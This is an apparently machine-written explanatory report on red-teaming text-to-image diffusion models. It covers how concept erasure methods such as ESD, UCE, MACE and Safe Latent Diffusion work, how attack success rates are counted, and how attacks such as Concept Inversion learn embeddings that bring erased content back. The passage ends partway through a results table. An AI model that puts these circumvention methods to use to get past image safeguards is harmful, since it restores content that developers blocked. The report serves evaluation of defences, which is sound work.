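# Red-teaming text-to-image generators and the reliability of concept erasure

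## How a text-to-image generator works and where its safeguards sit

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 with public weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. It gained more than 10 million users within two months, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Such generators learn from enormous collections of captioned images taken from the web, so they also learn to draw things their developers don't want them to, including nudity, gore and close imitations of living artists' work.

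One response is concept erasure, which changes a trained generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept. A concept can be nearly anything a prompt can name. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) includes objects such as the Eiffel Tower, a painter's style, abstract notions like freedom, and sensitive categories like violence. The paper distinguishes erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Erasure doesn't start from a list of examples, since a model may have learned what a church looks like from a large and unknown share of its training images. This report calls the edited generator the erased model and the version before the edit the original model.

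Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a safeguard fail, in order to measure how reliable the safeguard is. For an erased model, this means looking for any way to make it generate the church again. Following one prompt through the generator helps show what those ways are.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it gradually, predicting the noise at each step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder.

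The text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors called embeddings, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* records that the first version of Stable Diffusion uses an existing encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and that its developers left that encoder unchanged while they trained the rest. The denoising network receives only the embeddings, not the words, so any other input that produces similar embeddings will have a similar effect, whether or not it contains the word "church".

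The denoising happens on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement because working on full-size images took too much computation. Its autoencoder has an encoder that shrinks an image to a small array, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers). Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. At each step the denoising network, called a U-Net, takes in the current latent, the step number and the text embeddings, and estimates the noise. The sampling procedure then subtracts part of that estimate from the latent. After about 50 steps, the decoder turns the final latent into the finished picture.

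The text gets into the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries Q come from the picture in progress, the keys K and values V come from the text embeddings, and d is the length of a key. Each location in the picture compares its query with the key of every token and takes in a blend of the values, weighted towards the best matches. A patch where a steeple is forming will draw mostly on "church". But the U-Net has other layers too, and these do not depend on the word. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts, and found that self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car's features even where the prompt did not contain the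 word "car". A model's knowledge of a concept is thus not all in one place, which makes the choice of weights to edit a real decision.

Training teaches the U-Net to predict noise. The developers take an image, encode it as a latent z, add a random noise sample ε in an amount set by the step t, and get a noisy latent z_t. They then adjust the network's weights θ to reduce

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\varepsilon,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

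Here c stands for the caption's embeddings, ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, and the expectation averages over images, captions, noise samples and steps. The loss is the squared distance between the added noise and that prediction. The same loss applies to every training image, so the model learns from any image the developers don't remove from the data beforehand.

A model with only this training tends to follow prompts loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthens the prompt's effect. During training the developers randomly drop the caption some of the time (10 per cent of it, in the last stages of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. At generation time the sampler runs both predictions and combines them:

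$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+w\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one entry of the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with "a church on a hill". At w = 0 the result is 0.20, so the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 it is 0.30, the plain conditional prediction. At w = 7.5, the value in CompVis' sample code, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well above either prediction. Where the two predictions agree, the result is the same for any w, so guidance exaggerates only what the prompt changes. Ho and Salimans define w to be smaller by one, so the same setting would be 6.5 in their paper. The technique spread fast, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among its adopters.

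The same arithmetic can push a picture away from a concept. With a negative prompt, the sampler replaces the unconditional prediction with the prediction for the unwanted concept. If the unconditional prediction is 0.20, the prediction for "a village on a hill" is 0.25, and the guidance scale is 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.575. If the negative prompt is "church" and its prediction is 0.30, the result is 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.25 − 0.30) = −0.075. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes the village from a church.

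### Safeguards along the path

Developers can intervene before the model exists, at the prompt, inside the network, during the denoising, or once the picture is done.

The earliest intervention is to filter the training data. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the makers of GLIDE removed all images containing people. ("NSFW", not safe for work, is the field's label for explicit or disturbing material.) The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed images that a detector had marked as explicit. Gandikota and colleagues put the model's training at 150,000 GPU-hours, so retraining is rarely practical when a developer discovers a problem after release. The filtering also only partly worked. On the same 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from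 version 2.0. Users also complained that the filtering had hurt image quality.

A prompt filter examines the text before the generator runs. Lists of forbidden words make poor filters. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected thousands of real prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, and an automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5 per cent of them toxic. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 uses a language model at this stage to classify and rewrite requests, according to *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023). Developers can also give such a model safety training, which teaches it to recognise unwanted requests and refuse them before any image is generated.

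Concept erasure edits the model's weights, usually in the U-Net and sometimes in the text encoder. Its main attraction is that it takes little compute and data. For example, Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs 1,000 small training updates and no new images.

Guidance at generation time changes the noise prediction, as the negative prompt does, and leaves the weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, computes a third prediction for a written list of unwanted content. It steers away from that prediction only in the entries of the latent where a threshold test indicates that the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content. It can also start after some steps, so that the composition of the picture forms first. Kim and Qi classify such methods as a form of erasure too, but the distinction matters because a user who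 controls the software can switch guidance off and restore the original model.

The last safeguard is the output classifier, which inspects the finished picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4's classifier compares an embedding of the picture with a fixed set of concepts, which its developers deliberately kept hidden, and replaces the picture with a black image if it finds a match (DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page reproduces the description). Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered this classifier in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore.

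### Who attacks, and with what access

How well any of these safeguards works depends on who is trying to get past it. A user of a hosted service types prompts and sees images or refusals, while the operator controls everything in between. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own computer and can change any part of it. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository keeps the safety checker in a separate folder from the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder, and a person running the model locally can leave it out. Websites could leave it out too. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator on one public site, Lexica, with examples they knew the checker would withhold, and it produced the images apparently without restriction.

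Only safeguards built into the weights can still restrict someone who has them. These are data filtering, erasure and any safety training the released model received. Gandikota and colleagues made this their main argument for erasure in 2023, saying that because the method removes the concept from the model itself, it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Much of the red-teaming since then has tested that claim.

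In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights or gradients. (A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output, so the attacker can use it to decide how to adjust the input.) In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. These terms match the two kinds of attacker only loosely, because a developer's red team may use white-box access to test a service whose users will never have it. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), which introduced one of the early automated attacks on these models, defends this practice on the grounds that a red team has a different purpose from an attacker and should use all the information available. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) calls the need for white-box access that attack's main weakness. Which view is right depends on whether the model's weights are public. If they are,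 an attacker has white-box access too. If the model is available only as a hosted service, a successful white-box attack reveals a flaw but doesn't show whether an outsider could find it.

It also matters whether the attack was made for the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises afresh against that defence. A transferred attack is a prompt found against one model, such as the original, and replayed against another, such as the erased version. A successful transfer is alarming because it takes almost no effort. A failed transfer is weak evidence of safety, since the prompt may fit quirks of the model it came from and an attack built for the new target might still work.

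Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, very often version 1.4. For example, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested seven safeguards on it. The original 1.4 weights are public, so anyone who wants the erased content can download the unedited model and ask for it directly. An attack on an erased copy therefore tests the erasure method but gives the attacker nothing new. The result would matter in practice if a developer used the same method on a model and released only the erased version. Even then, results on the 2022 model do not automatically carry over to later designs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) judged ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different scheme called flow matching.

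### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teamers report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden content. Before measuring it, they must choose which prompts to use and who judges the pictures.

The most common prompt set for inappropriate content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which contains 4,703 real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from Lexica. They fall into seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. The judge is usually a program, though it may be a person. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects a broader range of inappropriate images. Some studies use a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text. All of them make mistakes, which make the measured ASR less accurate.

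It also matters what counts as one attempt. In an invented example, a developer has erased churches from a generator, and a red team writes ten prompts and makes five images with each.

| Churches among a prompt's five images | Prompts with this result | Church images in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **All** | **10** | **10 of 50** |

The same model, prompts and images give three different ASRs, depending on how the red team counts success. The ASR is 20 per cent if each image is counted separately, because 10 of the 50 images show a church. It is 60 per cent if a prompt succeeds when at least one of its five images shows a church, because 6 of the 10 prompts meet that standard. It is 10 per cent if most of a prompt's images must show a church, because only one prompt qualifies.

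None of these is the wrong way to count. A patient attacker needs one good image and can discard the rest, so the 60 per cent describes that person's prospects better; the operator of a service who wants to know how much forbidden material is leaving the system will care more about the 20. *At least one success* is a common rule outside image generation too. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), on attacks against language and vision-language models, counts an attack as successful if any of its runs succeeds. But the rule makes the ASR depend on how many tries the tester allows. If each image had an independent chance p of showing a church, the chance of at least one in k tries would be

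$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 20 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 67 per cent in five tries and almost 99 per cent in twenty. The invented table shows 60 instead of 67 because its churches are concentrated in a few prompts. Even a model that fails on one image in a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a hundred tries. ASRs from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies report the number of images per prompt and the rule for combining them.

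Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards to make ten images for each I2P prompt, and NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 39 per cent of the images. They also estimated that someone who runs 25 of the prompts should expect at least one batch in which 96 per cent of the images are inappropriate. Nobody had optimised the prompts against any defence. An attack success rate (ASR) for an erased model needs similar baselines, showing how often the original model draws the concept when asked and how often the erased model still draws it without an attack.

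## How concept erasure changes the model

Most erasure methods start with only the concept's name. Kim and Qi sort these methods into three groups by how they use the name. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights through many small training updates. Closed-form editing calculates new weights from a formula. Inference-time methods intervene while the model generates the picture, without changing the weights. A few other methods start from pictures of the concept and make the model less likely to produce anything like them.

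Each erasure method's training or formula covers only some inputs. How the edited model responds to the others is a side effect of the edit, and a red team would test those inputs first.

### Fine-tuning: Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) dates from 2023 and is still a standard point of comparison. Gandikota and colleagues began with a statement of what the edited model's probabilities should be:

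$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, x for a picture and c for the concept's name. P(c|x) is the original model's probability that the name fits the picture. Pictures that look like churches therefore lose probability relative to all others, and η (eta) sets how much.

A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions correspond to the gradients of their logarithms. Taking the logarithm of the formula and applying Bayes' rule gives a target for the noise prediction:

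$$\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\leftarrow\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the concept direction, which is what the word "church" adds to the original model's prediction. The target is the unconditional prediction minus η times that direction. Negative prompting uses much the same arithmetic, but here training builds the result into the weights.

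A one-dimensional example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the original model predicts 0 without a prompt and 1 for "church", so the concept direction is 1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's result is 0 + 7.5 × (1 − 0) = +7.5. With η = 1, ESD's target for "church" is 0 − 1 × (1 − 0) = −1. The sampler then applies ordinary guidance to the edited model and gets 0 + 7.5 × (−1 − 0) = −7.5. The word now pushes the picture away from churches as hard as it used to push towards them. (This assumes that training hits the target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.)

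Suppose some other input also gives a prediction of 1 in the original model. ESD's target doesn't include that input. If training leaves its prediction at 1, the push is still +7.5 and the model draws a church.

Training uses two copies of the model. The copy being edited partly denoises a picture from the prompt "church". The other copy, whose weights are frozen, predicts the noise in that picture once with the prompt and once without it, and these two predictions determine the target. An update then moves the edited copy's prediction for "church" closer to the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared distance between that prediction and the target. The developer supplies the name of a concept and gets back a U-Net of the same size that runs in the same software.

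The developer also has to choose which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net, and ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it where the prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed elements of his style from theirs. The wider effect was an advantage for erasing nudity, because many prompts that produce nude images never mention nudity. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

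A larger η removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to pictures of other things. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83 per cent of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. At η = 10, it removed 92 per cent of the nudity and lowered the accuracy by 34 per cent.

ESD worked well on artists' styles. Thirteen people looked at an artist's real works, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. The average was 3.85 for real works, 3.21 for the original model's imitations and 1.12 for imitations made after ESD-x. Results for objects were less predictable. The share of images that a classifier recognised fell from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent for "French horn", but only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent for "church". Some of the church pictures still showed the building but without crosses.

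ESD's loss covers a single text input, the concept's name, and the partly denoised images generated from it. The effect spreads to other wordings because they share the same weights. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in 38 on average from the edited models. They concluded that ESD responds to meaning and does not overfit to particular words. That seems fair, but about half of the tower images survived the change of wording. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes ESD for targeting one concept without considering others that are close to it in meaning. A red team would therefore try synonyms and descriptions, and then embeddings that don't correspond to any words.

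Other fine-tuning methods aim at different targets. Kim and Qi describe Ablating Concepts as tying the erased concept to a broader category, so that a request for a cat might produce some other animal. Forget-Me-Not has no replacement concept and instead pushes the attention scores for the concept's name towards zero, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue against using the same generic target every time, because erasing one concept affects others. Their method picks a target for each concept that keeps those side effects small.

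Developers can also fine-tune the text encoder. Kim and Qi point out that an edited encoder will work in any generator that uses the same encoder, though training it takes a large, carefully prepared set of safe and unsafe examples. The edit covers the prompts in that set but doesn't stop an attacker who can skip the encoder and feed embeddings straight into the U-Net.

Other researchers have changed ESD when reusing it, so "ESD" may refer to different edits in different papers. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 updates per concept at ten times the original learning rate. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a loss adapted for flow-matching generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, which uses velocities because these models predict velocities instead of noise.

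### Closed-form editing: Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, UCE, that erases concepts without training. UCE replaces only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn text embeddings into keys and values.

The developer supplies a list E of concepts to edit, with a destination for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. To erase churches, the destination might be "building". For each matrix, UCE then finds the new version W that minimises

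$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The target v* is the output that the old matrix gave for the destination. The first sum therefore makes "church" produce the keys and values that "building" used to produce, and the second keeps the outputs for the preserved concepts where they were. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

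$$W=W^{\text{old}}+\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}\left(v_i^*-W^{\text{old}}c_i\right)c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_k\in E\cup P}c_kc_k^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The whole edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. The version of UCE in *Empty SPACE* (2026) has a third term that guarantees the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts.

The formula fixes what W does at the listed embeddings, as closely as the lists allow. But W is a single linear map, so every other embedding has to follow. The simplest case has one edited concept c and a small penalty λ on any change to W, as in TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises. The output for any embedding e is then

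$$We=W^{\text{old}}e+\frac{c\cdot e}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\left(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c\right)$$

The edit changes each embedding's output in proportion to c·e, the embedding's overlap with the concept's name. Suppose that c has length 1, λ is negligible, and the edit lowers one entry of the output for "church" from 1 to 0. If "chapel" has an overlap of 0.8 and its entry was 0.9, the entry drops to 0.1. If another embedding has the same original entry but an overlap of only 0.1, its entry drops to 0.8, and the later layers receive almost the same signal as before. A red team attacking UCE would therefore search for embeddings that point in a different direction from the listed names but still produce church-like keys and values.

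Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time and prompted the edited model for each by name. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 per cent of images, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD-u and 78.2 per cent for the original model. For churches, the figure was 8.4 per cent. Accuracy on the classes left in place was 79.8 per cent, whereas ESD-u reduced it to 63.2 per cent. The edited model still drew ordinary scenes well after the method had erased 100 artists, but its image quality collapsed at 500, even though the formula preserved the other 500 artists in the collection.

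### Erasing many concepts at once: MACE

UCE edits the embeddings of the concept's name, but the text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embeddings of the other words in the prompt also contain some information about the concept. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MACE*: when they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

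MACE (mass concept erasure) first removes the traces that a concept's name leaves in the surrounding words. It uses a least-squares edit like UCE's to change those words' keys and values. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, they become what they would have been if the prompt had mentioned the sky instead. This step doesn't change the keys and values of the name itself.

The next stage deals with the name itself. For each concept, the original model generates eight pictures, and a segmentation tool marks where the object is. MACE then trains a LoRA module, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix, to reduce the attention from the marked area to the name. Most of this training uses the later denoising steps. In the early steps, portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray are much the same vague face, so an edit there would damage both. Finally, another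 least-squares calculation merges all the modules into one set of weights.

Lu, Wang and colleagues tested the result by erasing 100 celebrities and keeping another 100. A face recogniser identified the erased people in 4.3 per cent of their pictures, down from 96.5 per cent, and the retained people in 84.6 per cent, down from 93.9. The merging step was essential. When they instead took a weighted sum of the modules (and trained them evenly across the denoising steps), the erased faces almost disappeared, but the model could draw only 32 per cent of the retained ones. Even the full method did noticeably worse with 100 concepts than with 10, which they warn could be an obstacle to erasing thousands.

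MACE covers more inputs than UCE because it includes the words around a concept's name, and its developers used GPT-4 to write varied prompts for each concept. All of those prompts contain the name, so a red team would try prompts that lead to the concept without naming it.

The choice between UCE and MACE also depends on the generator. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. MACE needs a diffusion model's denoising schedule, so it can't edit autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece.

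### Making the concept less likely

ESD, UCE and MACE change what the model generates from particular prompts, whereas likelihood reduction is meant to make images of the concept improbable for any prompt.

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to erase a concept. Ordinary training lowers the noise-prediction loss on an image, which makes the model more likely to generate similar images. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on images of the concept. The developer has to decide when to stop, because the loss is a squared error with no upper limit and the model uses the same weights to generate everything else.

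Task vectors reach a similar result by subtraction. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tuned the U-Net to draw the unwanted concept, using pictures of it with an empty caption. The difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights is the task vector, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*-\alpha\left(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta^*\right)$$

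If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.06, and the edited weight is 0.44 at α = 1 or 0.38 at α = 2. Because the caption is empty, the edit isn't tied to any wording.

Pham and colleagues wanted this independence because they had found that ESD blocks a concept only for embeddings close to its name. They searched for embeddings at various distances from "Van Gogh" that would produce his style, and the ESD model still produced it for embeddings far from his name.

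The researchers could test the idea thoroughly only on a toy model, which drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0, and by subtracting a task vector. Then they tried every prompt on a grid. A grid with five values for each number has 5⁸ = 390,625 prompts, and some of them made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. On every grid they tried, it was much harder to get a 0 from the task-vector model. Such an exhaustive search is impossible on Stable Diffusion, so the experiment supports the principle but gives no guarantee for a full-sized generator.

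Choosing α is difficult there because a small value stops the model from drawing the concept when given its name but not when given other embeddings, and a large value harms unrelated pictures. To set α, Pham and colleagues collected 100 varied embeddings that made the original model draw the concept. They gave these and the concept's name to the edited model, scored the edit by the single image that most resembled the concept, and weighed that score against the damage to unrelated pictures. They also left some layers unedited, which preserved more of the model's other abilities.

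With gradient ascent or a task vector, the edit depends on which examples of the concept the developer used. A red team is therefore more likely to find a gap in the kinds of pictures the edit covers than in the wording of prompts, where neither method leaves an obvious one. The team might try unusual versions of a church that the examples didn't represent, or supply part of a church and ask the model to finish it.

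### Guidance at generation time: Safe Latent Diffusion

Given a user's prompt p and a written description S of what to avoid, a sampler with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) calculates

$$\bar{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+w\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\right]$$

$$\gamma=\mu\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The safety term γ is the direction of the unwanted content, scaled by a factor μ that is set separately for each entry of the latent. This factor is 0, and guidance proceeds as usual, where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted content by at least the threshold λ. Elsewhere, μ increases with a strength setting, up to 1.

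Suppose a developer sets S to "church". The unconditional prediction is 0, the prediction for S is 1, and a user's prompt about a wedding gives 0.9. Without SLD the result is 7.5 × 0.9 = +6.75. If μ reaches its cap, the result is 7.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.75. SLD has cancelled the push towards the church and added a slight push away from it, while ESD in the earlier example reversed the push completely. SLD also has a momentum term, which strengthens the correction where its direction stays the same from step to step.

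Schramowski and colleagues defined four settings for SLD. The weakest waits 15 steps before it intervenes and uses a threshold of 0, and the strongest starts immediately with a threshold of 1. On the I2P prompts, the share of images that their detectors flagged fell from 39 per cent without SLD to 29, 19, 13 and 9 per cent as the settings grew stronger. The 9 per cent figure is roughly the detectors' false-positive rate, so the true share may be lower. A plain negative prompt gave 18 per cent.

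SLD compares noise predictions rather than words, so it applies to any prompt, including ones nobody anticipated. But it depends on how the model responds to the description S. The default description is a list of about twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the direction from such a mixture is too coarse, so weak guidance fails to remove the content and strong guidance spoils harmless parts of the picture. A red team would look for unwanted content that the description represents poorly, or that forms before the guidance starts.

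Kim and Qi's 2025 survey counts a wider range of safeguards as inference-time erasure. Some adjust the prompt's embeddings before generation, and others use a language model to rewrite the prompt or detect an attack. These safeguards work on whatever their filter or language model recognises.

### What prompting with the name can show

The standard test of an erased model is to prompt it with the concept's name and count how often the concept appears in the images. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran this test on ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, and repeated it with three synonyms for each class. They generated 200 images for each name and each synonym. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the class.

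| Method | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonym | The nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| Ablating Concepts | 98.3 | 83.4 | 98.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| SLD, medium setting | 84.1 | 67.4 | 98.5 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

The test is good at exposing failure. Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not hardly erased these objects at all, and no attack is needed to find that out. (The comparison comes from MACE's developers, who tuned their own method and ran the others at recommended settings.)

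Testing with the erased class's name is less useful for ranking the methods that pass. UCE erases the class more thoroughly than ESD-u when the prompt uses the name, but less thoroughly when it uses a synonym. With UCE, the rate for the erased class is about 14 per cent of the original model's for the name and about 28 per cent for a synonym. This is consistent with UCE's formula, which applies only part of the edit to other words.

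The result also depends on how well the original model draws the concept. In the ESD experiments, a classifier recognised only 15.6 per cent of the original model's cassette players and 0.6 per cent after erasure, so most of the apparent success was present before the edit.

Prompting a model with the name of an erased concept reveals little when every method passes the test. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on ten objects and three art styles. When prompted by name, the concept appeared in 4.4 per cent of images for UCE, 3.6 for ESD-x, 2.2 for task vectors, 1.0 for ESD-u and 0.6 for gradient ascent. The methods differed much more in how they damaged unrelated concepts, on which accuracy was 75.0 per cent for UCE, 60.4 for task vectors and 52.2 for gradient ascent.

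A low score on prompts that name the erased concept doesn't show why the concept is missing. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. A landscape in place of a church could therefore mean that the model can no longer draw churches (removal), or that it still can but no longer does so in response to the word "church" (avoidance). The name is also the one input that ESD and UCE were built to handle, so the standard test checks them where they should be strongest.

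## Searching for an input that brings the concept back

Trying synonyms by hand is a slow way to find the inputs an edit missed, and in 2023 several research groups automated the search. Their attacks all adjust the input to reduce some quantity that should be small when the input makes the model generate the erased concept.

The attacks differ in the access needed to find an input and to use it. Only someone who runs the model and can insert a learned embedding can use one, but anyone can type a prompt into a hosted service, even if finding that prompt required full access to the weights.

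### Concept Inversion: learning an embedding

Textual inversion began as a way to personalise a generator. A user supplies a few pictures of, say, their own cat, and the technique learns an embedding for a made-up word, so that prompts with that word produce the same cat. Pham and colleagues, who later developed the task-vector method, turned this into an attack called Concept Inversion in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Their attacker has the erased model's weights and some pictures of the concept from an image search, and looks for the embedding v that minimises

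$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\varepsilon,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the model's original training loss, except that the erased model's weights θ stay fixed and only the embedding changes. The latent z_t comes from a real photograph of a church with noise added. An embedding that helps the model predict the noise in church photographs should also steer it towards churches when it generates a picture from scratch. In the one-dimensional example of ESD, the word "church" gave a prediction of −1 after the edit, but some other input might still have given +1, and Concept Inversion searches for such an input.

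The attacker is not allowed to change the weights, since anyone who can retrain the model on pictures of churches could teach it to draw them again. For each search, Pham and colleagues used 6 pictures of a style, 25 of a person or 30 of an object. Optimizing the embedding usually took 1,000 updates on one GPU.

"Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models" tests attacks on seven safeguards for Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts, negative prompts, SLD and Selective Amnesia, which trains the model to produce substitute pictures when given the concept's name. Ordinary textual inversion worked on the five that change the model's weights, but failed on negative prompts and SLD.

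A small calculation shows why a negative prompt is harder to overcome. In the ESD example, guidance turned the original model's prediction of 1 for "church" into +7.5. Ordinary textual inversion would find an embedding that also gives a prediction of about 1. With "church" as the negative prompt, the result for that embedding is only 1 + 7.5 × (1 − 1) = 1. To get back to +7.5, the embedding has to give a prediction of about 1.87, nearly twice as strong as the word itself. Pham and colleagues therefore compared the results after guidance and minimised

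$$\left\lVert \left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+w\big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)\right]-\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+w\big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big)\right]\right\rVert_2^2$$

The first bracket is ordinary guidance towards the concept c, and the second is guidance towards v with c as the negative prompt. SLD needed a further change because its momentum term makes each correction depend on the earlier ones. Keeping all of them in memory was impractical, so the attack approximated them from a subset of the steps.

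The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object, first when the prompt named it and then when the prompt used the learned embedding. The original model scored 77.9 per cent on average and 79.6 per cent for churches.

| Safeguard | Ten objects, by name | Ten objects, after attack | Church, by name | Church, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.8 | 87.4 |
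| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 72.6 |
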